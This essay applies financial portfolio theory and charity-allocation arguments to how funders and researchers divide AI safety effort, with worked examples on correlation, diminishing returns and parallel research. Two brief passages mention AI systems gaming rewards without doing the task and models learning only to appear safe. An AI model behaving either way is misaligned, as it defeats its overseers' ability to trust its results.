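# Portfolio and Diversification Reasoning for Allocating AI Safety Effort

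## What a portfolio is, and what is being allocated

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, whether because people lose control of a system or because someone uses one to do great harm. It includes laboratory research on AI models and political work on the rules that developers have to follow. The people doing this work disagree about which efforts will help and how long they have. Many of them use the financial term "portfolio" when they discuss how to divide their limited resources.

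An investor's portfolio is all the assets the investor owns. The term implies that an investor should judge each asset by what it adds to the rest, not on its own merits. Applied to AI safety, this idea raises the question of whether a donor, or a whole field, should back the single line of work that looks best or spread effort over several. Economists worked out a precise answer for shares and bonds in the 1950s. How much of it applies to safety depends on what people are dividing and what they want from it.

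### Who divides what

Money is the easiest resource to count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists about $409 million in 2025 from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and about $1 billion expected in 2026. The next largest on the list for 2025, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some dollars appear twice. These sums are small compared with the industry's own spending. In *About me and Manifund*, Austin Chen of Manifund, writing as akrolsmir, guessed that the world spent $100–500 million on AI safety in 2025 and $100–500 billion on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems and the computers and products around them.

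Money does little without people to spend it well. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250 million in 2026, but found only three publicly named staff on the team that would distribute it. Researchers are also scarce, and each has one career to allocate.

The third resource is computing power, or compute, and AI companies control most of the compute relevant to AI safety. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that splits its compute among research that makes models more capable, safety research, and customers, so any increase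 for safety must come from the other two. Academic groups mostly depend on others for compute. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia has promised British labs $50 million of compute a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

Political attention is harder to measure, but people compete for it as they do for grants. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both US parties responded. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed several international agreements, which the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists in order of difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such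 as making biological weapons. Testing models before release is harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself is harder still. These proposals compete for diplomats' time, so a year spent negotiating the ban leaves less time for the speed limit.

Those making these choices range from a student picking a career to a government. Some set aside money for one idea. In 2026, Astralis Foundation, which pools money from private donors, and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*). ARIA, a British government research agency, funds teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification (ARIA, *Funded projects*).

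Most of the options for allocating AI safety effort are research agendas or governance strategies. A research agenda is a line of safety research with its own assumptions about what will make AI safe. Interpretability researchers, for instance, bet that people can learn to read a model's internal workings, while debate researchers bet that AI systems arguing against each other will help a human judge spot errors. A governance strategy works through laws, agreements and institutions.

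People also divide effort among possible futures. In this field, "timelines" means a probability distribution over when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. In a talk, Cotton-Barratt (2017) divided that distribution into four scenarios, in which transformative AI arrives within 10 years, in 10 to 25, in 25 to 60, or later. Each called for different work; for example, a person who starts a doctorate today is too late for the first scenario but well placed for the second.

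### Markowitz's two assets

The mathematics of portfolios comes from the economist Harry Markowitz. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) begins with the simplest rule an investor might follow, which is to maximise expected value. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An asset with an even chance of gaining 30 percent or losing 10 percent has an expected return of 10 percent.

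Someone who follows this rule never needs to diversify. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its assets, so no mix can beat putting everything into the asset with the highest expected return. If two assets tie for highest, any mixture of them is as good as either alone.

Markowitz rejected the rule because it never favours diversification, though he observed that investors do diversify and are sensible to do so. He started from the premise that diversifying is sensible and looked for a rule that would recommend it. His paper therefore gives no reason to diversify to owners who are risk neutral, meaning they care only about expected value and not about how widely the outcomes are spread.

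His replacement adds a second quantity, variance, which is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the return. The asset above always returns 20 percentage points more or less than its average of 10 percent, so its standard deviation is 20 percent. Markowitz's investor likes expected return and dislikes variance.

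Correlation measures how far two bets tend to succeed or fail together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall in step, at 0 the fate of one gives no hint about the other, and at −1 they move in exactly opposite directions. For a portfolio with a share w₁ in one asset and w₂ in another, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the formula is:

variance = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

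Suppose a portfolio is split equally between two assets, each with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The first two terms of the variance are then 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01 each, and the last is 0.02ρ. The total variance is 0.02 + 0.02ρ, so it depends only on the correlation, ρ.

| Correlation | Variance of the portfolio | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 14.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.036 | 19.0% |
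| 1 | 0.040 | 20.0% |

The assets with two possible outcomes show why. If two of them are independent, then half the time one gains while the other loses, and the investor earns exactly the average of 10 percent. At a correlation of 0.8, this happens only one time in ten. At a correlation of 1 it never happens, and holding both assets is the same as holding one. The expected return is 10 percent in every row of the table, so the investor gives up no expected return for any reduction in variance.

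Diversification is no longer free when the assets have different expected returns. If the second asset's expected return were 6 percent instead of 10, the half-and-half portfolio would have an expected return of 8 percent, so the investor would give up two percentage points for lower variance. Markowitz called a portfolio efficient when no other offers a higher expected return at the same variance or less, or a lower variance at the same expected return or more. The choice among efficient portfolios depends on the investor's preferences, which the theory does not prescribe.

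The number of holdings in a portfolio is a poor guide to how well it protects the owner. Markowitz's example was an investor with sixty different railway shares, who is less well diversified than one with the same money in railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In *Markowitz Revisited*, Markowitz (1976) stressed that when holdings' returns are strongly correlated, the spread of the portfolio's return stays wide however many holdings there are. If every pair of the 20 percent assets above had a correlation of 0.8, an investor holding equal amounts of each could not get the standard deviation below about 17.9 percent, even with thousands of them.

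### What the theory takes for granted

Investors can use this result because markets supply, more or less, the conditions it needs. Safety work supplies few of them.

Markowitz's formula starts from the investor's beliefs about returns. He left open where those beliefs come from, although he suggested using figures from some past period as a first estimate and then correcting them by judgment. Investors can do this for a share, which has a record of past returns. Interpretability has no such record, because there has not yet been an occasion to test it against the catastrophe it should help prevent. People can still write down their guesses, and Markowitz allowed that an investor's probabilities may be partly subjective, but the resulting allocation is only as good as those guesses.

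It also needs a correlation matrix, which gives the correlation between every pair of holdings. Ten agendas make 45 pairs, and estimating that many correlations is hard even when data are plentiful. Palomar's textbook *Portfolio Optimization* (2024) reports that most practitioners either combine Markowitz's plain model with rules of thumb or avoid it. Errors in the estimated inputs are one well-known reason.

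In portfolio theory, holdings are also divisible, so an investor can put 7 percent of a fund into one share. But a research group below a certain size gets nothing done, and a treaty negotiation with 7 percent of the resources it needs is probably worse than none.

The owner must also be risk averse, meaning willing to give up some expected return for less variance. Without risk aversion, the theory reduces to maximizing expected return, the rule that Markowitz rejected.

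The last condition, which he put in a footnote, is that an owner's choice of portfolio must not change the returns on the assets. Buying railway shares does not make a mining company more profitable, and a small investor can buy more shares in a company without lowering their return. In safety work, what one person does often changes the value of what another does. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a campaigner who believes AI is imminent and tells everyone that it will certainly arrive in five years. If it takes 25, people will remember the false alarm, and the campaigner will have damaged the work of those preparing for the later date. Agendas can also help one another, as when one produces a tool that makes another's experiments possible. And because of diminishing returns, the next million dollars given to a crowded agenda may do less good than the last million did.

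Markowitz's proof that a risk-neutral owner should hold a single asset depends on that footnote. If returns fall as a holding grows, a risk-neutral owner can have a reason to diversify that has nothing to do with variance.

### Why spread at all?

The usual goal of safety work is to make catastrophe less likely. Gan's regulator, for example, tries to minimise the accumulated hazard of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long progress can be delayed. It is not obvious why anyone with that goal should give up anything to reduce variance.

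Investors usually dislike variance because losing half their savings would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. But reducing catastrophe risk from 20 percent to 19 is worth as much as reducing it from 3 percent to 2, because either reduction makes the same disaster one percentage point less likely.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and a funder can back one of two agendas. Agenda A has an even chance of cutting the risk by 10 points and an even chance of doing nothing. Agenda B will cut it by 4 points for certain. Under A, the risk is equally likely to end up at 10 or 20 percent, so the overall risk is 15 percent. Under B, it is 16 percent. A is much more uncertain, but the 15 percent figure already includes that uncertainty, so it shouldn't count against A again. A funder who chooses B accepts a higher probability of catastrophe in exchange for predictability.

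Variance can even point the wrong way. In one of Gan's simulations, a policy of moving compute from customers to safety research, with the largest transfers early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Treat catastrophe as an event that either happens or does not, scored 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. The policy raises that variance from about 0.19 to 0.25. Nobody would hold this against it. (The percentages follow from Gan's assumptions about how dangerous full-speed development is, and are not forecasts.)

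Some owners may still want a surer result for their own reasons. Some altruists, for example, care whether they personally made a difference, and there is a literature on this preference. But it needs a separate argument, which Markowitz does not provide.

The better-known case for a safety portfolio rests on raising the chance of success, and so expected value, rather than on variance. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, pointed out that safety researchers are uncertain what future systems will look like, and argued that teams with different assumptions make it "more likely that at least some of us will be right."

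Suppose either of two agendas would be enough to prevent a catastrophe if it worked. Each has a 40 percent chance of working with the whole budget and a 30 percent chance with half. If the two succeed or fail independently, splitting the budget evenly gives a 51 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 40 percent for funding only one. Splitting is therefore better even for a funder who doesn't care about variance.

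Now suppose the two agendas share a hidden assumption, so they work or fail in exactly the same circumstances. Splitting then gives 30 percent, and the funder should have concentrated on one agenda. In the investor's table, correlation changed the spread but not the expected return. Here it changes the expected value, because success does not add up across agendas the way dollars do. So correlation matters at least as much to a safety funder as to an investor, but for a different reason, and people who say "diversify" without saying which reason they mean often talk past each other.

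### One person's choice and the community's total

The portfolio that counts is the sum of everyone's safety work. An investor saving for retirement has to live on their own returns, but if AI goes well, everyone benefits, whichever agenda was responsible.

Cotton-Barratt proposed handling this in two steps. First, the community would discuss how likely each scenario is, how fast returns diminish on work aimed at it, and how much leverage people have there, meaning how much good a year of effort does if that scenario turns out to be the real one. This discussion would produce a picture of the ideal portfolio. Each person would then look for the places where the community falls short of it and ask which gap they are best suited to fill. He illustrated the second step with Harry, Hermione and Ron, who must each take one of three tasks. Hermione is the best at all three, but she can do only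 one, so the sensible arrangement gives each of them a task they do fairly well and gets all three done.

The total can therefore be diversified even if individual funders are not. Suppose the ideal split between two agendas is 60 to 40, and other funders have put $80 million into the first and $20 million into the second. A newcomer with $5 million who copies the ideal split would put $3 million into the first agenda, which is already overfunded, when the whole $5 million should go to the second. Cotton-Barratt likewise thought that most projects should have one main scenario in mind, because people with concrete plans find opportunities that they would miss with vague ones.

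The same holds even more strongly for careers. A researcher who spends a fifth of each week on each of five agendas will probably be good at none of them, whereas money is easy to split. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay for people in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, is more doubtful about direct safety work as a career. It recommends spreading across worldviews instead, and suggests two ways an individual could do so: a "meta" career, which supports the work of others, or earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating the income.

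All of this assumes people can see what others are doing. If twenty donors notice the same gap in the same month and each gives enough to fill it, the area goes from underfunded to overfunded. Cotton-Barratt thought that individuals who each pursue their own best opportunity would in theory reach the right total allocation, as long as they keep adjusting to what others do.

A funder's size also matters. A donor with $50,000 can treat the rest of the field as fixed and fund what is missing. Coefficient Giving cannot, because it gave nearly seven times as much in 2025 as the next funder on Manifund's list. Its allocation largely determines the field's, so how it should allocate its own money is nearly the same question as how the field should allocate its money.

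## The case for concentrating on the best option

The economist Steven Landsburg made the best-known argument against spreading gifts in *Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997), a column for the online magazine Slate. He argued that people who care about the recipients of their charity should give their whole donation to the cause they think most worthy. In his example, a donor has money for both CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. By sending the first $100 to CARE, the donor judges CARE to be the better use of that money. After the gift, CARE still needs money and hunger is about as widespread as before, so the same judgment should apply to the next $100.

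Suppose the donor is planning to give to CARE and hears that a stranger has just sent it $100. That would hardly be a reason to switch to the cancer society. The donor's own first $100 does exactly as much for CARE as the stranger's, so having given it is no better a reason to switch. Landsburg suspected that people who split their gifts often do it to feel good about giving.

Investors are in a different position from small donors. In a column excerpted in the blog post *Charitable Diversity* (2007), Landsburg says that buying Microsoft shares goes a long way toward meeting the goal of adding technology stocks to a portfolio, so the investor can move on to other goals. A few hundred dollars donated to fight world hunger leaves the problem almost as large as before.

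The reasoning is a piece of calculus. Let V(x, y) be the good done when two causes have x and y dollars in total. If a donor adds Δx to one and Δy to the other, then:

change in V ≈ (∂V/∂x)Δx + (∂V/∂y)Δy

Here ∂V/∂x is the marginal return of the first cause, meaning the good done by its next dollar, and ∂V/∂y is that of the second. If Δx + Δy is fixed, the change in V is largest when the whole gift goes to the cause with the higher marginal return. The approximation holds as long as the gift is too small to change the marginal returns much. Econlib (2008), an economics website, published a plain version of this condition, which is that your donations won't turn the most important cause in the world into the second most important unless you are both extremely wealthy and extremely generous.

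The case for giving everything to the best charity still holds when the donor is uncertain about the charities. In the example from *On not diversifying charity*, a post on a discussion forum, Charity A saves one life per $1,000 and has $10 million, while Charity B saves 0.9 lives per $1,000 and has $5 million. Either might be a fraud. A donor with $100 may want to give $50 to each, so that one fraud could waste only half the gift. But the charities would then have $10,000,050 and $5,000,050 instead of $10,000,100 and $5,000,000, and the people who need help are almost exactly as exposed to fraud either way. If the figures for lives saved already allow for the chance of fraud, the split also lowers the expected number of lives saved from 0.1 to 0.095, a 5 percent loss that the donor accepts in return for a lower chance of wasting the whole gift. Some philosophers defend this preference, called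 difference-making risk aversion, on other grounds.

Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be cautious with their own welfare, but should maximise expected welfare when they choose between gambles that affect others. He accepts that donors sometimes have good reasons to split their donations, and thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions.

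### Objections to the single gift

Donors who follow Landsburg's rule take account of what others have already given, which answers the common complaint that the advice would be disastrous if everyone took it. *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), a debate on the blog Slate Star Codex, starts from a critic of effective altruism who asked what would happen to domestic charities, among others, if all donors followed the movement's approach. If a million people gave to the top charity, it would run out of good uses for the money, its marginal return would fall, and the next donor should choose another one. This does not solve the coordination problem described earlier, in which many donors fill the same gap at once.

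Salmon's *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, disputes the assumption that the donor's total is fixed. Many people give when asked, and a person who gives $100 to each of two appeals might not have given $200 to either. This is a strong objection for household giving, but it matters much less for a foundation that has already set its budget for the year, or for a researcher, who can spend the same working hours on another agenda after turning one down.

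The claim that one donor is too small to matter has a subtler problem. In *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)*, Christiano (2013) asked how much risk altruists should take with money they invest now to give away later. His "knee-jerk response" was that they should be risk neutral, because twice as much money does twice as much good and one person's savings are tiny beside the world's philanthropy. He then found this "fishy" because people's giving rises roughly in proportion to their income. If markets do 10 percent better, charities should have about 10 percent more money, so an altruist whose investments do well will tend to have more to give at the same time as everyone else.

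Even a tiny donor has to consider how fast returns diminish for the cause as a whole. This matters especially for AI safety, because much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. A small donor who also holds AI shares will be richest when the foundation is richest, which is when their gift may add least.

Christiano still favoured risky investments, because he thought that returns to most causes diminish slowly and that shares pay well for their risk. He also thought that altruists who support the same cause should each choose investments that bring the group's combined holdings closer to the right mix, even if that means putting all their own money into one kind of asset.

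### Finance as a mistaken analogy

When a post urged the AI safety field to diversify its research as investors diversify their holdings, an interpretability researcher commented that the analogy was mistaken. The commenter argued that investors pay to cut variance, whereas safety researchers probably shouldn't care about it and should maximise the expected reduction in risk.

On this view, how people are divided among research agendas should depend on comparative advantage and on how the returns to each agenda change as more people join it. A person's comparative advantage is in the work where their edge over other people is greatest or, if they have no edge anywhere, where they lag least. The commenter reported being much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried.

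Comparative advantage can justify spreading people across agendas even when one agenda is better and returns never diminish. Suppose a year of typical work does 1.5 units of good in interpretability and 1 unit in evaluations, which test what AI models can do. Ana does twice as much as a typical researcher in interpretability and a typical amount in evaluations. Ben is the reverse. If both work on interpretability, they produce 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 units. If Ben works on evaluations instead, they produce 3 + 2 = 5. A planner who ranked the agendas without considering who would work on them would put Ben on interpretability, where he does less good.

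The commenter expected returns to rise at first, because doing research entirely alone in a field is very hard, and to fall later. The commenter was unsure when they would start to fall, since AI safety is so small compared with the rest of machine learning. Returns might even keep rising for a long time if alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) lowers the risk only once it is fully mature. In that case, the commenter thought, everyone should work on the kind of AI most likely to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

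At the end, the commenter conceded that they probably agreed, on balance, that a diverse portfolio is good because of the value of information (the gain from learning something that improves later choices), but thought this far from obvious. So the commenter objected mainly to borrowing a reason from finance, and was open to other reasons for variety.

### Three return curves

A simple example makes the disagreement about returns exact. Suppose that exactly one of two agendas rests on the right assumptions, with a 60 percent chance that it is A and a 40 percent chance that it is B. Work on the wrong agenda does no good. A risk-neutral planner divides 100 researcher-years between them, giving a to A and b to B.

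With linear returns, each researcher-year on the right agenda does one unit of good, however many came before it. The expected good is 0.6a + 0.4b. Putting everyone on A gives 60 units, a 60/40 division gives 36 + 16 = 52, and an equal split gives 50. Each researcher-year moved from A to B lowers the expected good by 0.2 units. The planner should therefore put everyone on A, even if the odds were only 51 to 49. Landsburg's donor also faces roughly linear returns, because any smooth curve is approximately linear over a small enough range.

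Concentration matters even more when returns have a threshold. Suppose an agenda does no good until it has had 100 researcher-years, at which point it succeeds if its assumptions are right. If the planner has 100 researcher-years, putting them all on A gives a 60 percent chance of success, while any split gives zero because neither agenda reaches the threshold. With 200, the planner could complete both and be certain of success, but with 150, the 50 left over after completing A would do no good on B.

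Thresholds also cause trouble for the small giver's rule. If A needs 100 people and has 40, one more does no good unless another 59 follow. The marginal return is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a newcomer can't use it to choose an agenda. In practice, nobody knows where a threshold lies. If the threshold for each agenda is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 researcher-years, each researcher-year adds one percentage point to the chance of reaching it. Expected returns are then linear again, and the planner should still put everyone on A.

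With logarithmic returns, the good done on the right agenda grows with the natural logarithm of the effort, so each doubling adds the same amount. The planner maximises:

0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b, where a + b = 100

The derivative of ln a is 1/a, so the marginal returns are 0.6/a for A and 0.4/b for B. If one were higher than the other, the planner could do more good by moving a little effort towards it. At the best division they are therefore equal:

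0.6/a = 0.4/(100 − a)
60 − 0.6a = 0.4a
a = 60

The planner gives 60 researcher-years to A and 40 to B. This split is a maximum because both marginal returns fall as effort rises. The same steps work for any number of agendas, and each agenda's share of the effort equals its probability of being right. The planner is risk neutral throughout, so diminishing returns alone can be enough to justify spreading effort.

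This result depends on the logarithm, whose marginal return, here 0.6/a, becomes infinite as a approaches zero. A planner must therefore give something to every agenda with any chance of being right. A more realistic curve is ln(1 + a/k), where k is the amount of effort at which the marginal return falls to half its starting value. The marginal returns are then 0.6/(k + a) and 0.4/(k + b), and setting them equal gives a = 60 + 0.2k, up to the limit of 100.

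| k, in researcher-years | Best division between A and B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62 / 38 |
| 50 | 70 / 30 |
| 100 | 80 / 20 |
| 200 or more | 100 / 0 |

How widely the planner should spread effort therefore depends on the size of the field relative to k. If 100 researcher-years would use up only a small share of an agenda's opportunities, the planner should concentrate, even though returns are diminishing. This is why the commenter's point about the field's small size matters.

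In the plain logarithmic case, a giver can sometimes supply a quarter of the field's money and still count as small. In an earlier example, other funders had given $80 million to one agenda and $20 million to another, while the ideal split was 60 to 40. The next million does 0.6/80 = 0.0075 units of good in the first agenda and 0.4/20 = 0.02 in the second. The second agenda stays ahead until its total reaches about $53 million, so a newcomer with up to $33 million should follow Landsburg's advice and give all of it to the second agenda.

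If the field had already put $60 million into the first agenda and $40 million into the second, a newcomer with $1 million would do best to split it 60/40. But giving it all to the first agenda would do only about 0.3 percent less good. Small donors therefore lose almost nothing by concentrating, even when the field as a whole should diversify.

### Which curve does safety research follow?

The evidence on this consists largely of people's judgments, and they point in different directions.

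Tomasik (2013), in *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, argues that donors to large charities that can easily expand should be roughly risk neutral and should not diversify, but that for small start-ups "the exact opposite is true." The first money may decide whether a project starts at all. After that, returns can fall quickly, because the first few employees may be much better qualified than later ones, and because there may be less left to discover as research into important questions goes on. Many safety organisations are small and young, so his start-up case probably fits them better than his large-charity case. *Philanthropic diversification*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly exempts very large gifts and very small charities from the argument for giving to a single charity.

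*rohinmshah's shortform*, a post about alignment research at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about growth. In it, rohinmshah says that there is a lot of work to do and that hiring more people gets more of it done, and takes much the same view of using AI systems for alignment research. If so, k may be large, at least at a big company that already has managers and computing power. But rohinmshah also warns that a new hire's work may look good only because the people judging it are bad at evaluating it. That would make returns look higher than they are.

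Christiano also warned against confusing short-run diminishing returns with long-run ones. A person who has thought of only one good use for $1 million will get little from a second million if they must spend it immediately, but with time to think they may find another use that is nearly as good. If the OpenAI Foundation, with its small grant-making team, struggles to spend its money well this year, that would show how little thinking and hiring it has done so far, not that safety research is running out of useful projects.

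Formal models can't settle the matter unless someone measures the returns that go into them, and a model's assumptions about what happens at the end can also distort the answer. Gan notes that if a model assumes a company will serve its customers less after it finishes developing its most capable systems than it would have at a slower pace, gains that come from that assumption will appear to come from safety research.

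The returns curve may also differ between agendas. A mathematical proof that a system is safe is probably worth little until it is complete, so its returns are close to a threshold. Tests that catch dangerous behaviour can be useful one at a time, so their returns may be closer to linear at first and then diminish as the obvious tests run out. A funder could get some idea of how fast its own returns are falling by comparing the last grants it approved with the best it turned down. Returns are falling slowly around its present budget if the two look equally good, and fast if the rejected ones look much worse. This comparison relies on the funder's judgment of proposal quality, which may be a poor guide to how much each project would reduce the risk.

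## The case for spreading work across research agendas

A planner who knows each agenda's odds of success and how its returns change with added effort can calculate how far to spread work. People who favour a safety portfolio usually doubt that anyone knows the odds. Each agenda rests on claims about what advanced AI will be like, and researchers cannot fully check those claims until such systems exist.

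### Covering the assumptions

In 2017, the AI safety researcher Krakovna sorted research agendas by the claims behind them. One claim concerns how closely future systems will resemble present ones. Many present systems use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error to earn a reward, and they sometimes find ways to collect the reward without doing the task. If future systems learn the same way, experiments on today's systems are a good guide to them. Researchers who doubt the resemblance have more reason to work from theory. Krakovna placed industry researchers closer to the experimental end of this spectrum than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the foundations of AI agents.

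Other claims are about method. Researchers can write down what they want a system to do, or have it learn from human feedback. They can state a goal concretely, as in "keep the air breathable", or abstractly, as in "avoid harm". They may also expect advanced AI to be a single agent or a collection of separate parts, some of which check the others.

Krakovna thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. MIRI's work was controversial, but she valued it because no other group worked from the same combination of assumptions. For the same reason, she wanted more people to study systems built from separate parts, and she wanted more experiments on reward gaming because most work on that problem was abstract. She also suggested that funders could screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery.

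Her more recent map of the field instead divides alignment research into components and enablers, according to a University of Maryland talk notice that lists her as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind working on tests for dangerous capabilities. Components are parts of an aligned system, such as reward design (giving the system the right objective) and generalisation (making sure its good behaviour carries over to new situations). Enablers, such as interpretability, make the components easier to get right. Unlike groups with rival assumptions, components are not alternatives to one another, because a system with a well-designed reward is still unsafe if it generalises badly.

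### A field that leaned one way

The 2022 post that provoked the complaint about finance analogies said that safety researchers had long put a very large share of their effort into reinforcement learning, partly because they considered it more general than other kinds of machine learning. Meanwhile, the wider research community concentrated on deep learning, which trains large neural networks and by 2022 looked at least as promising a route to advanced AI. The post argued that the safety field's leaders could easily have avoided this mistake by diversifying.

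The example is less clear-cut than they suggested. The paper Krakovna cited in 2017 was reinforcement learning research that used human feedback to teach a system to do a backflip. Developers later used the same idea to train language models, and Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several of its later methods would have been impossible without it. So the concentrated bet partly succeeded. The example still supports a narrower claim, that a field should keep some people on approaches its leaders don't favour. According to the 2022 post, the loss from neglecting a problem often grows faster than the time spent neglecting it, so a field that switches late loses more.

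They worried that if researchers with similar judgment each chose the area they thought most important, the whole field would end up in a few areas. They did not ask individuals to diversify, since a person may do best by specialising. They also saw a practical benefit in variety, since researchers who disagree about whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden leap can each get on with their work without first settling the question.

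Even people with a favourite agenda sometimes support spreading work across several. In a reply under *My overview of the AI alignment landscape*, a researcher most excited about interpretability and inner alignment (making sure a system learns the intended goals) also wanted resources spread more evenly across the field.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In its 2023 post, Anthropic based its research portfolio on how hard AI safety might be. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough focused research can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

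The company planned a different contribution for each level of difficulty. If the problem was easy, its safety work would mostly speed up beneficial uses and reduce everyday harms. If the difficulty was intermediate, the company hoped that at least some of its techniques would work. If the problem was unsolvable, it would collect evidence of that and warn others. It planned to focus mainly on the intermediate scenario, where it thought research was most likely to change the outcome.

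Anthropic chose its interpretability research partly to fill a gap left by its other work. If its training methods succeed so well that a model passes even very hard tests, the model may be safe, or it may have learned only to appear safe, which is one of the worst cases. Anthropic thought that telling these apart was nearly impossible by other means but "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it called a big, risky bet.

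This portfolio is narrow by Krakovna's standard in that all six of Anthropic's research lines rely heavily on studying present models. The company said that empirical work would have the most relevance and impact. If future systems are very different from present ones, much of this research could lose its value at once. A company can reasonably specialise in what it does best, but the field then has to get its theoretical work elsewhere.

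Anthropic still had the post on its website in July 2026. The company warned in it that its plans were short-term bets and that it expected to reallocate resources as it learned which scenario was real, so the post is a better guide to its reasoning than to its present spending. Anthropic also wrote that in a near-pessimistic scenario the world might have to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. The speed limit on self-improving AI that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 is a milder measure than a halt, and it doesn't show that the company believes it is in such a scenario.

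### One success among several

Economists studied similar choices in weapons research during the Cold War. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, examined when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects with the same aim. He found the case for parallel projects strongest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

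*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961, in which the Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months.

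With one prototype, the Air Force has a 60 percent chance of being stuck with a poor design. With two, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, and the expected cost is:

$20 million + 0.64 × $50 million + 0.36 × $100 million = $88 million

The same calculation for other numbers of prototypes gives this table. The last column adds $1 million for every month the Air Force waits.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
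|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype more than pays for itself, even though the Air Force will discard one of the two. The third costs more money than it saves, but it is worth buying for the time it saves.

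Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out a cheaper method, which is to build one prototype at a time and stop at the first good design. With up to three attempts, this method costs $80.4 million and takes 65.7 months on average. If each month saved is worth more than about half a million dollars, the Air Force does better to build two prototypes at once.

Time matters to AI safety in the same way. A field with thirty years could try one agenda, learn from its failure and move to the next, but a field with five may have to run several side by side. Scherer found, however, that when each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of success, spreading attempts over two rounds was much more profitable than making them all in one, while further rounds added little. The case for waiting is stronger when a failed attempt teaches researchers something useful for the next one.

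The wartime atomic bomb project shows how unreliable early rankings can be. American officials initially backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. Their ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separating uranium by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and officials cancelled the production plant in November 1942. If they had backed only the centrifuge, they would have had to start again.

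### Substitutes and complements

The Air Force needed only one good fighter. Whether AI safety also needs only one success depends on the agendas. Take again two independent agendas with a 30 percent chance each. If either is enough to make AI safe, the overall chance of success is 51 percent, as before. If making AI safe takes both, the chance is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent

Economists call the agendas substitutes in the first case, because each can do the other's job, and complements in the second, because each is worth more when the other works. (Both figures change if the agendas tend to fail together.)

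Whether agendas are complements or substitutes also affects where more effort does the most good. Suppose one agenda has a 90 percent chance of working and the other 10 percent, and a funder can add 10 percentage points to either. If the agendas are complements, improving the weak one raises the overall chance from 9 to 18 percent, while improving the strong one raises it to only 10 percent. If they are substitutes, improving the strong one raises the overall chance from 91 to 100 percent, while improving the weak one raises it to only 92 percent.

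The case for spreading effort is stronger when agendas are complements, meaning several must succeed, than when they are substitutes, meaning any one success is enough. Neglecting one complementary agenda can waste the work on all the others. If the agendas are substitutes, a field should keep improving its best one until further improvement becomes difficult.

Training methods are often substitutes. Anthropic works on process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following steps that people approve of instead of for its results, and on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. Either might produce a well-behaved model without the other. Krakovna's example of breathable air applies similar reasoning to a single system. If the system has both a direct rule about clean air and a general aversion to harm that covers pollution, the rule can hold when the aversion fails.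 Using several safeguards in this way is called defence in depth.

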